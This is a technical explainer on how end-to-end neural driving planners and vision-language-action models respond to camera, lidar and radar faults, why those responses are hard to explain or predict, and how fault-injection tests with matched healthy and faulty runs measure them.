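# Explaining and predicting how neural driving systems behave when sensors fail

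## How a learned driving system works and how its sensors fail

An automated car measures its surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar times laser pulses to find distances, and radar uses radio waves to find both distance and speed. A computer uses these measurements to plan a trajectory, the sequence of positions the car should occupy over roughly the next 3 to 8 seconds. The car then steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it, and the cycle repeats several times a second. In many recent systems, deep neural networks do most of the planning. A neural network is a large mathematical function. Developers set its parameters by training it on examples, often recordings of human driving, instead of writing rules by hand.

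A self-driving car's camera can freeze, its lenses can collect mud, and a knock can turn its lidar by a degree. People who build, certify or investigate these cars want to know why a car behaved as it did, or how it would behave under a fault that has not happened yet. The answers depend on how the driving system is built and what the failing sensor sends it.

### From sensor data to steering in three designs

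Take a car that follows another at a distance of 30 m. The car in front begins to brake.

The older design is a modular pipeline, in which separate programs do separate jobs in sequence. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the steps. A localization module works out where the car is on its map. Perception detects the car in front and estimates its position and speed, and prediction forecasts its path over the next few seconds. Planning computes a trajectory that stays clear of it, and control turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some modules may contain neural networks, but the modules exchange information that an engineer can read, such as "car, 30 m ahead, slowing". If the car fails to brake, an engineer can tell from the log whether perception missed the car in front or planning failed to account for it. The drawback, according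 to *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024), is that errors pass from each module to the next and accumulate.

An end-to-end planner uses one network for the whole driving task. Developers train the network as a unit, using errors in the final path to adjust every earlier stage. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) credits Pomerleau with the first vision-based neural driving model, in 1988. The current line of camera-to-steering networks began with Bojarski and colleagues (2016), who trained a network to steer from camera images alone. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the commercial turning point to 2024, when Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12 replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network.

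*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner. In each cycle, it takes in a colour image of 160 by 704 pixels, an overhead grid of lidar returns covering 32 m by 32 m, and two numbers for the next point on the route. Together, these inputs contain about 470,000 numbers. A separate branch of the network condenses each sensor's data into features. A fusion stage merges the two sets of features, giving less weight to areas that the network estimates to be unreliable, and a last stage produces the trajectory as waypoints, one after another.

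The features in the middle are activations, which are intermediate numbers without labels. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) attributes the opacity of such systems to the large number of parameters that produce these activations. The planner of Tao and colleagues also outputs a depth map, a map of what each pixel shows, and a set of detected objects. Research planners such as UniAD and VAD build detection, tracking and mapping into one network. Engineers can read all of these outputs, but the planning stage also receives internal features, so a correct depth map does not prove that the path depended on it.

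A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is built on a language model. An encoder turns the camera images into a series of vectors, which the model processes in the same way as fragments of text. The series also includes the route instruction and the ego status, meaning the car's recent speed, acceleration and position. The model then generates its output piece by piece, often starting with a sentence of reasoning ("the car ahead is braking, so slow down"). The trajectory comes next, either as coded coordinates or from a separate decoder attached to the language model. A controller follows the trajectory as before. Anyone can read whatever reasoning the model generates, but that reasoning may not have influenced the trajectory.

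### What the network receives when a sensor fails

A sensor fault is any difference between a sensor's data and what a healthy sensor would report. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these. It counts bad weather as a fault. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard on malfunctioning electronics, does not. Fog and glare fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers the limits of systems that work as designed.

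A fault's origin matters to whoever repairs the car, but sorting faults by what arrives at the network's input is more useful for forecasting behaviour. The network has no access to the origin, and the same fault can reach the network in quite different forms. For example, to simulate a crash in a sensor's driver software, the fault-injection toolkit that Possenti and colleagues published repeats the last good frame if the sensor is a camera, but delivers an empty frame if it is a lidar or a radar.

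| What the network receives | Typical causes | Flagged or silent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: a black image, an empty lidar scan | Loose connector, crashed driver, water in the housing | Usually flagged |
| Old data: a repeated or late frame | Frozen electronics, slow processing | Flagged if software checks frame times; otherwise silent |
| Noisy data | Ageing detector, weak amplifier, rain, fog | Flagged when severe, silent when mild |
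| Partly blocked data | Mud, a water drop, ice, half a frame lost in transmission | Depends on how much is missing |
| Misaligned data | Vibration, a hard bump, heat, a careless repair | Usually silent |
| Plausible but false data | Radar reflections, another car's lidar, a faulty internal filter | Usually silent |

A silent fault is one that the system does not flag, so it keeps treating wrong data as good. (Possenti and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean a data stream that has stopped.) The last column gives tendencies that follow from how each fault arises and what it takes to notice it, not measured detection rates.

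Missing and stale frames are the easiest failures to catch, because a program can compare time stamps and frame numbers without interpreting the picture. But it will miss a stale frame if the software that re-sends the frame also gives it a new time stamp.

Noise and blockage are harder because a health check has to distinguish a faulty sensor from poor conditions. In the toolkit's fog model, fog multiplies the strength of each lidar return by exp(−2σr), where r is the distance to the object and σ measures how strongly the fog weakens light per metre. Visibility equals 3.912/σ, so at a visibility of 100 m, a return from a car 30 m ahead keeps about a tenth of its strength even though the sensor is working properly. Possenti and colleagues present this as a simple way to grade severity and have not calibrated their settings against real degraded sensors. Blockage is also difficult because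 most of the data may still be good. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 kinds of camera fault, including dust on the lens and a plastic bag over it. A bag may block the planner's whole view, while dust leaves much of the picture usable.

Misaligned data pass every test of a single sensor, so software has to compare sensors to detect the misalignment. A lidar turned by 1° places a car 30 m ahead about half a metre to the side of its true position, yet the scan is sharp and arrives on time. Possenti and colleagues remark that each sensor "still appears healthy", and that gradual drift is especially dangerous because the system keeps working while its sensors' measurements slowly diverge.

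False data can be just as clean. A radar echo that bounces off a roadside structure can appear as a vehicle that does not exist, and a faulty filter inside a lidar can delete valid returns and leave what looks like open road. (Deliberate attacks can produce false data too, but they are a subject of their own.)

Adding a second type of sensor gives only limited protection against sensor failure. Possenti and colleagues observe that methods for combining sensors often assume that degradations are independent. This assumption holds reasonably well when low sun blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distance. It can fail when the fault is in timing or alignment, because the data from each sensor then look good but contradict each other. Tao and colleagues add that most existing fusion networks weight their inputs by the content of the features, without considering physical reliability.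 Damage in one patch can therefore spread through the combined representation.

### A frozen camera behind a braking car

Two cars drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 30 m apart. The leader starts braking at 4 m/s² just as the follower's front camera freezes. The network then keeps receiving the last good frame, which shows the leader 30 m ahead. Suppose that no other sensor covers the road in front, that nothing flags the fault, and that the follower holds its speed until the picture returns and then brakes at 6 m/s².

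The leader travels 15²/(2 × 4) = 28.1 m before stopping, so the follower has 58.1 m in which to stop. It needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m to brake. At 15 m/s, it covers the remaining 39.4 m in about 2.6 s, or 26 copies of the same image at ten frames a second. If the freeze is shorter than that, the follower stops in time. If it lasts 3 s, the follower hits the stationary leader at about 8 m/s.

All of this assumes that the follower holds its speed. If it slows gently during the freeze, at 1 m/s², it can avoid a crash in a freeze of up to about 3.6 s, but if it speeds up at the same rate, the limit falls to about 2.1 s. The outcome therefore depends on the fault response, which is the change in driving behaviour that a given sensor fault causes.

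An engineer could often work out a modular pipeline's response on paper. Perception would report a car at a constant 30 m, the planner's rules would treat that as steady following, and the ego vehicle would keep its speed. An end-to-end planner has no such rules to read. Its input is also strange, because the road surface in the image has stopped moving while the ego status still gives a speed of 15 m/s. That combination never occurs when the sensors are working, and an engineer cannot work out the network's reaction to it on paper.

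Experiments on robot arms suggest how driving systems may respond when a camera fails. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T, on simulated handling tasks with one of their two cameras either blacked out or frozen. A black image could change the direction of movement at once, while a frozen one at first left the commands almost normal. The paper compared movements with and without the fault by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. With the wrist camera frozen, the median similarity was 0.99 to 1.00 over the first 20 steps, about one second. Between steps 50 and 79, roughly 2.5 to 4 seconds in, it had dropped to between −0.10 and 0.07.

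Freezing the camera that overlooks the scene also did more harm than blacking it out. The two models completed 28.9% and 51.6% of their tasks with the camera blacked out, but only between 5.8% and 9.3% with it frozen. Data on the arm's own position, the counterpart of a car's ego status, helped noticeably against the blackout and much less against the freeze. The timings will not carry over from an arm to a car, but a tester who watched only the first second of a freeze could easily have concluded that it did no harm.

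### Explaining a decision and predicting a fault response

Suppose the camera freeze lasted 3 s and the cars collided. An investigator wants to explain why the following car did not brake. A developer who has not yet released the car wants to predict what it will do if the camera freezes, for how long, and in which situations. These tasks require different evidence. A large table of test results may predict behaviour quite well without explaining any of it. Correctly explaining one crash may also be of little use for the next fault.

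Zablocki and colleagues adopt three questions from earlier legal scholarship and say an explanation should answer at least one of them: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases got different decisions. They also distinguish whether people find an explanation convincing from whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that actually led to the output. They warn that methods which produce explanations after the fact do not guarantee faithfulness, because their designers may have optimized them to persuade.

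Two explanations fit the crash in the frozen-camera case equally well. The follower may have kept its speed because the picture showed the leader at a safe distance, or because the network gave the picture little weight and mostly continued the motion in its ego status. A black image should change the plan a good deal if the first explanation is right, but only a little if the second is. A faithful explanation can therefore support a prediction, at least for faults close to the one it explains, whereas one that is only plausible may lead to a wrong prediction.

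### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers check such predictions with two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, the network receives recorded sensor data, with or without an added fault, and plans a path at each moment, but its plans don't affect the data it receives next. In a closed-loop test, run in simulation or on a track, the car follows the plan, and the network then receives what the sensors record from the car's new position. The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues alters recorded frames, so it suits open-loop tests. Tao and colleagues ran closed-loop tests of their planner in the driving simulator CARLA and measured how much of each route it completed and how many infractions it committed.

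A common open-loop measure is the average displacement error, or ADE, the mean distance between planned and reference positions over the planning horizon:

ADE = (1/N) × Σ ‖pᵢ − rᵢ‖

Here pᵢ is the planned position at the i-th moment, rᵢ is the reference position, usually where the human driver went, and N is the number of moments compared. Suppose the human driver in the recording and the car in front both braked at 4 m/s², but the network, given the frozen frame, plans to continue at 15 m/s. At half-second intervals over 3 s, the errors are 0.5, 2, 4.5, 8, 12.5 and 18 m, so the ADE is 7.6 m. This large error is a clear warning, but the ADE does not show the direction of the error. A plan that fell short of the reference by the same distances would also have an ADE of 7.6 m, though it would not hit the car in front.

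The recording also contains a cue that the network would not have on the road. The human driver braked, so the recorded ego status shows the car slowing down even while the image is frozen, and a network that relies on ego status may plan to slow down for that reason alone. In closed loop, no human driver is braking, so if the network holds its speed, the ego status stays at 15 m/s, the real gap shrinks, and the test ends with a measured distance to the leader's bumper or with a collision.

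## Why the network's decisions are hard to explain and to forecast

Developers can print every parameter of an end-to-end planner and log every activation while the car drives, but it is hard to work out from those numbers what rule the network would apply to a frozen camera image. The difficulty comes partly from the network itself, partly from training data that may not determine the response to a fault, and partly from the way a moving car changes its own inputs.

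### Many meanings in one unit

Researchers often find that a network's units, or neurons, do not each stand for one thing, such as a car ahead or a wet road, which makes the network hard to explain. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a neuron in a vision-language model that responded strongly to circles, squares, pink and red, and only weakly to triangles and blue. One meaning can also spread over many units. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) examined two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPAD, and found several internal features that responded to a car ahead, with different sensitivities to its distance, type and colour.

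A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the core idea as a counting argument that features cannot each have their own neuron if they outnumber the neurons. Each feature instead gets a direction in activation space, and the directions share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions, an example small enough to work through by hand.

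Suppose the five directions lie 72° apart in a plane, with "cyclist" at 0°, "wet road" at 72°, "toll booth" at 144° and two other features at 216° and 288°. The first unit's activation is the cosine of the feature's angle, so it is 1 for a cyclist, 0.31 for a wet road and −0.81 for a toll booth. An engineer who logs 0.31 from this unit cannot tell a wet road from a faint cyclist. Later layers can distinguish the two because they use both units and measure how far the activations point in each feature's direction. A cyclist alone gives 1 for "cyclist" and at most 0.31 for any other feature, so later layers that discard values up to 0.31 keep only the cyclist.

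When a cyclist and a toll booth appear together, their directions partly cancel, leaving a value of 0.19 for each. "Wet road", whose direction lies between theirs, gets 0.62, so it is falsely detected while the cyclist and toll booth are missed.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), superposition works when few features are active at once and the network can tolerate some interference, so rare features are natural candidates for it. A sensor fault could disrupt this by activating features together that almost never occur together when the sensors work. For example, a camera might freeze on an image of a toll booth while the lidar later detects a cyclist. This is an inference from a toy model, and how much it matters in a real planner is an open question.

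It is also unclear how much polysemanticity comes from superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that polysemantic units appear even in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a similar warning. Whatever the cause, a list of the neurons that were active before a crash does not explain the crash.

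### No interface to test

In a modular pipeline, an engineer can test perception alone by running it on recorded frames and comparing the distances it estimates with surveyed ones. She can also test the planner alone by giving it the message "no car ahead" when a car is there, which shows how the vehicle will respond to any sensor fault that makes perception miss a car.

Joint training removes the point at which she would insert that message. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that when every stage is trained on the path error, the network can learn whatever intermediate representation suits the whole task. Suppose the front half of the network turns sensor data x into activations h = f(x), and the back half computes plan = g(h). Training compares only the plan with the human driver's path. If h is multiplied by any invertible matrix A and the first layer of the back half undoes the multiplication,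 every activation may change, but every plan stays the same, and so does the path error. The numbers in h therefore have no units and no correct values, and a test that an engineer writes for them may be meaningless after the next training run.

Motzkus and Bernhard describe the practical result as expensive cycles of collecting data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses. Even classifying a failure takes an experiment. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a network might drive into an obstacle: it has no internal representation of the obstacle, it cannot generate a suitable stop, or it represents the obstacle but that information has too little influence on the plan. Each needs a different repair. With a pipeline, engineers could usually tell from the log which one applied.

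To explain collisions by Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, Cercola and colleagues had to build pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle. A simple decoder trained on the model's visual features could tell the two scenes apart almost perfectly (0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), so the features encoded the obstacle. They then supplied the obstacle's exact position as a constraint during trajectory generation, without changing any of the network's parameters. In 24 closed-loop scenes where the car had to brake, collisions fell from 13 to none. Since the model could brake, the remaining explanation was that the encoded obstacle had too little influence on the trajectory.

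Pipelines have their own problems. Zablocki and colleagues note that their modules become entangled and hard to maintain, and that engineers choose the intermediate quantities by hand, with no proof that these are the best ones for driving. Even when people can read the messages passed between modules, those messages help explain a decision only if they contain the information that mattered to it.

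### Fusion mixes the sensors

A planner with several sensors loses another distinction once its fusion stage has merged their features. Let c and l be the camera's and the lidar's evidence for an obstacle, each between 0 and 1, and let one unit after fusion compute

h = max(0, c + l − 1)

When l is 1, h equals c, so the camera alone determines h. When l is 0, h is 0 whatever the camera delivers. The camera's influence therefore depends on what the lidar is measuring at that moment, and an engineer can't read it off the parameters as a fixed amount. With both scores at 1, h is 1, and removing either sensor brings it down to 0, so each sensor appears to account for the whole result. Later layers combine many numbers like h, each of which depends on both sensors. The fusion weights in a planner like that of Tao and colleagues show how much of each sensor goes into the mix, but not what the later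 layers do with it.

A connected sensor can also have no influence. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's images from iPAD, its internal activations did not change. Losing that camera would therefore not harm the planner, but the planner also would not use it to notice a car approaching from behind.

### Five braking rules that fit the same data

We keep the scores c and l and assume they are equal whenever both sensors are healthy. The network has to learn how hard to brake, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Here are five rules it could learn, where s is the value c and l share when both sensors are healthy. In both fault columns, there is a real obstacle in the road.

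| Braking rule | Healthy: c = l = s | Camera dead: c = 0, l = 1 | Lidar dead: c = 1, l = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | s | 0 | 1 |
| l | s | 1 | 0 |
| (c + l)/2 | s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| max(c, l) | s | 1 | 1 |
| min(c, l) | s | 0 | 0 |

All five rules agree on every example with working sensors. When the camera fails, two produce full braking, one produces half-strength braking, and two let the car hit the obstacle. More driving data with working sensors would not help distinguish them.

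The five are members of an infinite family. Any rule of the form

brake = c + (l − c) × g(c, l)

fits the healthy data perfectly, whatever the function g is, because l − c is always zero there. With the camera dead, the formula reduces to g(0, 1). The fault response is then the value of g at a point where the training data place no constraint on it.

How hard a car brakes when a sensor fails can depend on the weights its network had before training. Suppose a rule sets brake = a × c + b × l, where c and l are the camera and lidar readings, and is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Because c and l are equal in every example, each step changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. Training stops when a + b = 1. If both weights start at 0, they end at 0.5 each, and the car brakes at half strength when the camera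 fails. If a starts at 0.6 and b at 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2, and the car brakes at a fifth of full strength. Both runs use the same data and get the same score on any test where both sensors work.

Real sensors never agree perfectly, because glare, rain and noise cause small differences between c and l. These differences give the network some information about g near the healthy cases, but a dead camera produces input far from those cases.

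Developers can determine how a network responds to sensor faults by training it on faults, testing it on faults, or inspecting the rule it learned, if they can find it. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes training on faults for robot arms. In some training episodes, a group of cameras cuts out, either in short bursts or permanently from a random moment. A flag marks each missing camera and sets the weight of its image data to zero, so its pixels cannot affect the arm's movement. This works only if something sets the flag, and a camera that freezes undetected stays marked as available.

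Even if we knew which rule the network uses, that rule could still be wrong. The input c = 0, l = 1 occurs both when the camera misses a real obstacle and when a stray reflection makes the lidar detect one on an empty road. No rule that uses only these two scores can be right in both cases. Under the max rule, the car brakes for every such false detection, and under the min rule, it ignores every obstacle that one sensor misses.

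### Shortcuts in the training data

When several rules fit the data, training often produces a shortcut, a rule that relies on a convenient cue instead of the real reason for an action. Driving data contain many such cues, because most planners learn at least partly by imitating recorded human drivers.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It can achieve a low training error by braking only when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that waits for the light never brakes. With the dashboard masked, the same network has to use the view of the road, and it drives well.

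Recent motion can act like the brake light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, in which a network that receives past observations can work out the driver's previous action and repeat it. This strategy scores well because the driver's action rarely changes from one decision to the next. If a planner makes ten decisions a second and the driver starts or stops braking once every 20 seconds, repeating the previous action is right 199 times out of 200 and wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking.

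De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two networks had the same architecture, but only one received the car's past positions. That network predicted recorded actions better, yet it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with wide variation). In general, one cannot tell a cause from a cue that accompanies it using recordings alone. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as switching on the brake light and observing that the driver does not brake.

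Ego status creates the same problem for modern planners. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, 73.9% of which is straight driving. They built a small network that received the car's speed, acceleration, turning angle and route command, but no images. Its planned path was on average 0.35 m from the human driver's. VAD and UniAD, which received camera images as well as ego status, averaged 0.37 m and 0.46 m.

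Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images. Its ability to detect objects fell to zero, but its path error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. When they halved the speed in the ego status instead, the error rose to 3.19 m. The second result is not alarming in itself, because a planner should respond to its own speed. The small effect of the blank images is more worrying, because it means VAD was making little use of the camera to begin with. The average error also understates the damage, since the share of planned paths that hit another object rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. Someone who ran only the path-error test could wrongly conclude that VAD copes well with a dead camera.

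Later work found the same pattern in VLAs and showed its consequences more clearly. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the front camera image from Impromptu-VLA's input. The open-loop error rose by 7.1%, from 0.311 m to 0.333 m, while the safety score in closed-loop simulation fell by 14.6%. They tested only one model, and it already collided in 76.6% of runs with the image intact, so the collision rate had limited room to rise.

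Cercola and colleagues measured how far Alpamayo-1.5's planned path moved when they removed one input at a time. Removing the record of past motion affected speed control roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and about 12 times as much in a separate set of unusual scenes, such as roadworks and dense crowds. Vision had considerably more relative influence on steering than on speed. Anyone forecasting the effect of a blank camera therefore has to consider staying in lane separately from stopping in time. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) also found that vision and past motion dominate the trajectory, and that contradictory written reasons barely change it.

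Shortcuts can link things that an engineer would expect to be separate. In GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard traced a feature for "car ahead" to the score for obeying traffic lights. The link probably exists because a car close in front often means there is a junction. Mud that hides the car ahead might therefore change how the planner scores its response to a traffic light that is still clearly visible.

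Planners also rely on different shortcuts, so they respond differently to the same fault. Cercola and colleagues tested VaVAM, a planner that receives video but no ego status, by feeding it one frame over and over. It planned paths too short to reach the obstacle, presumably because nothing in the video was moving. A planner that relies mostly on its record of the car's speed might keep going when its video freezes the same way.

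### Small errors that change the next input

Suppose that, in closed loop, the planned path points half a degree too far left and nothing corrects it. At 15 m/s, the car drifts 13 cm to the left every second. After five seconds, it is 65 cm out of position, and its camera views the lane from an angle that is rare in recordings of competent drivers. The network's next plan may be worse because its input is less like its training data.

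Ross and Bagnell gave the standard bound on this effect in 2010. Consider a run of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for being off the road. The human driver always takes the same action in a given situation. Averaged over the situations that the human encounters, the network chooses a different action with probability ε. The bound assumes nothing about how the network behaves anywhere else. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

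J(network) ≤ J(human) + εT²

Until its first mistake, the network is in situations that the human would also have encountered, so its chance of making the first mistake at any given step is at most the error rate for that step. In the worst case, the car never recovers and makes a mistake at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Adding up the error rates over T steps gives εT, and multiplying by the maximum of T mistakes gives εT².

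At ten decisions a second, a ten-second run has T = 100. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the network would average 0.1 mistakes in an open-loop test, but the worst-case bound on the extra cost in closed loop is 10. For a 20-second run, the figures are 0.2 and 40, so doubling the length doubles the expected number of open-loop mistakes and quadruples the closed-loop bound. If the car always recovered within k steps, the extra cost would be roughly εkT, which grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

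Developers measure ε on healthy recordings, so the measured value no longer applies when a sensor fault changes the input, even before the network has made a mistake. If the error rate under the fault is 0.1, the formula gives a bound of 1,000 for the ten-second run. The cost cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is true but useless for forecasting.

Repeated planning can also help, since the car gets new chances to respond as it approaches a hazard, but Alpamayo-1.5 still usually crashed. In open-loop tests by Cercola and colleagues, 58.1% of its planned paths ran into a stationary obstacle. When they placed a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead in a closed-loop simulation, about four in five runs ended in a frontal collision, compared with about one in four without the vehicle. Stopping would have required only gentle braking, between 0.35 and 1.4 m/s². The two tests used different scenes, so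 the percentages are not directly comparable, and all the hazards were synthetic.

### Relying on systems known only by testing

A critic could answthat requiring an explanation holds the planner to a standard nobody else meets. People cannot fully explain their own driving, and an examiner licenses them after a short test without a theory of how their brains work. Engineers trust steel parts because they have measured how many load cycles similar parts survive. If a planner has driven safely through enough tests, refusing to use it until someone can explain its activations might keep a car that is safer than a human driver off the road. A low crash rate is also more direct evidence of safety than an explanation, which can be convincing but wrong.

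This is a good argument for relying on tests, but it covers only conditions that someone has tested or has reason to think are similar. Engineers have such a reason for steel, because more load means a shorter life, so a load between two tested loads should give a life between the two results. Driving examiners also have a reason, because people usually notice when mud covers the windscreen and slow down.

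Nobody can assume that similarity for a neural planner. He et al. shrank the camera image by 90% and enlarged it again, which blurred the view of the road and lowered the closed-loop safety score by 31.5%. Removing the image altogether lowered the score by only 14.6%, and replacing it with random noise lowered it by 5.4%. Anyone who had tested the missing image and assumed that a blurred one would do less harm would have been wrong. The critic therefore has to accept that a good record on healthy sensors, or on a few faults, does not by itself support a forecast for an untested fault.

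In the two-sensor example, a tester can identify the rule without looking inside the network. Switching off only the camera leaves c and min(c, l) tied at 0, and l and max(c, l) tied at 1. A second test with only the lidar off breaks both ties. But this works only because there are five candidates. If the network could have learned any member of the larger family, a tester would learn g at only two points from these tests, and the network's response to a camera half covered in mud, with c = 0.5 and l = 1, would depend on the value of g at a third.

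## Testing the car with faulty sensor data

Fault injection is the most direct way to find out what a planner does when a sensor fails. A tester corrupts the sensor data before it reaches the network, lets the network plan, and compares the result with a run on healthy data. The method works on any planner because the tester does not need to know which rule the network learned. It measures the fault response in the tested cases, which helps predict the response in similar cases but does not explain why the network reacted as it did.

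### Choosing the fault

Each test case specifies which sensor fails, in what way, how badly, when the fault begins and how long it lasts.

Most test plans start with one sensor at a time, because there are few single faults and the tester knows which sensor was responsible if the car leaves its lane. But a planner that brakes when either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle will pass every test in which one sensor goes dead, and hit the obstacle when both do. Rain, ice or a shared power supply can affect several sensors at once, so the plan should also include combinations of faults. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, blacked out a random rectangle in every camera image of several planners on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. At a severity of 50, the share of routes with a collision rose by 30 percentage points for planners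 with only forward-facing cameras, and held steady or fell for planners with six cameras. At a severity of 80, every planner failed.

The tester can compute the corrupted data or record them with a dirty or broken sensor. With computed faults, she knows exactly what she changed, can adjust the strength, and has the uncorrupted version of the same scene. Recorded faults have a realistic texture and change realistically over time, but she can't record the same moment again with a clean, working sensor. *PriorEye* (2026) combines the two methods by laying transparent overlays, captured from a real camera, over uncorrupted images.

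Some evidence suggests that even crude computed faults resemble real ones closely enough to be useful. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a steering network on computed corruptions and then tested it on a real street with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, in glare, and on a wet road. It completed all 12 runs, while the same network without the extra training completed one. However, both networks had learned to drive on that street, and faults that are realistic enough for training may still be too crude for predicting how a network will behave under real ones.

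The share of the picture lost is a poor measure of a fault's severity. When Huang and colleagues removed 44% of the pixels, cropping the edges moved the planned paths 2.2 to 5.7 times as far as lowering the resolution everywhere. Physical units, such as visibility in metres for fog, are easier to relate to the road. Testing only the worst level is risky. To save time on the road, Lambertenghi and colleagues began at the highest severity and tried lower ones only after a failure. This assumes that a milder fault does less harm, but in their offline tests, error did not rise steadily with severity for about a quarter of the camera corruptions.

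Whether a fault does harm can depend on when it starts. In the example of the frozen camera behind a braking car, the follower crashed because a 3 s freeze began just as the leader braked. If the freeze had begun more than 0.4 s earlier, the picture would have returned within the 2.6 s that the follower had to spare. A tester who starts the freeze at a random moment in a one-minute run will hit that 0.4 s window about once in 150 runs. Random onsets are suitable for estimating how often a freeze does harm, but a tester looking for the worst case should time the onset to a hazard. Suh and colleagues found a similar dependence on timing in robot arms, which can drop more objects if the cameras go black after the gripper has closed.

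Huang and colleagues froze the camera input in random bursts of up to 1 s or 3 s, and collision rates stayed close to normal. They attribute this to the planner still receiving up-to-date speed and position, but the random timing of the freezes may also have helped.

Testing several delay lengths shows where the response changes. On a real electric van at up to 4 m/s, Huang and colleagues delayed the plans of LTF, a planner with three camera views. With an extra delay of 0.5 or 1 s, the van completed all of its trips. With 2 s, the safety driver had to take over on both trips.

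### Running matched cases

Each faulty run needs a matching healthy run with the same planner, route, starting position, weather and random seed for the other traffic. Suppose 10 of 100 healthy runs end in a crash, and 18 of 100 faulty ones do. If the two batches used different scenes and the fault made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. If they used the same scenes, the tester can compare the runs pair by pair, and might find that 10 scenes ended in a crash both times and 8 more did so only under the fault. If the fault made no difference, each of those 8 pairs could equally well have gone the other way, and the chance of all 8 going the same way would be 2 in 256, or less than 1%.

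*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) applies the same principle to comparing planners. Each planner drives the same routes with the same random seeds, for 100 episodes in a familiar environment and 100 in an unfamiliar one.

Conditions in the healthy and faulty runs never match perfectly. Once the faulty car brakes late, the traffic around it reacts, and the two runs diverge. Repeated runs of the same planner can also differ. For one version of the planner UniAD, Huang and colleagues found that this variation was larger than the measured effect of their image corruptions. Testers therefore have to repeat the healthy runs too, to learn how much the results vary without a fault. On a real street, the light also changes, so Lambertenghi and colleagues ran all their camera tests in quick succession on one day.

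### Measuring the change

In an open-loop test, the tester can measure the distance between the faulty and healthy plans at each moment, using the ADE formula with the healthy plan as the reference. In a closed-loop test, she can also count collisions, lane departures and red-light violations, and record how much of the route the car completed and whether any alarm went off. If the model writes out its reasoning, she can track the reasoning too, as *Lost in Fog* (2026) does for a vision-language-action model under noise and fog.

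The tester should report collisions, route completion and how often the car gets stuck separately, because a fault can affect one and leave another unchanged. Huang and colleagues cropped the camera images of three planners to the middle 60% of their width and height. TCP and SimLingo completed about as much of their routes as before, but the share of routes with a collision rose from 7% to 40% for TCP and from 0 to 20% for SimLingo. ORION instead got stuck on 5 of 15 routes, up from 1, and its average route completion fell from 97% to 77%.

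In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight planners, the score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. A planner that stops for good when its camera fails could therefore get a better comfort score than it did with a working camera.

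Results for one planner don't reliably predict results for another. Blank images barely changed VAD's planned path, but on the same nuScenes recordings they raised the path error of BridgeAD, the planner in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), from 0.59 m to 2.76 m. With only the front view left, BridgeAD's path error rose by 15%, but the share of its planned paths that led to a collision more than doubled, from 0.09% to 0.22%.

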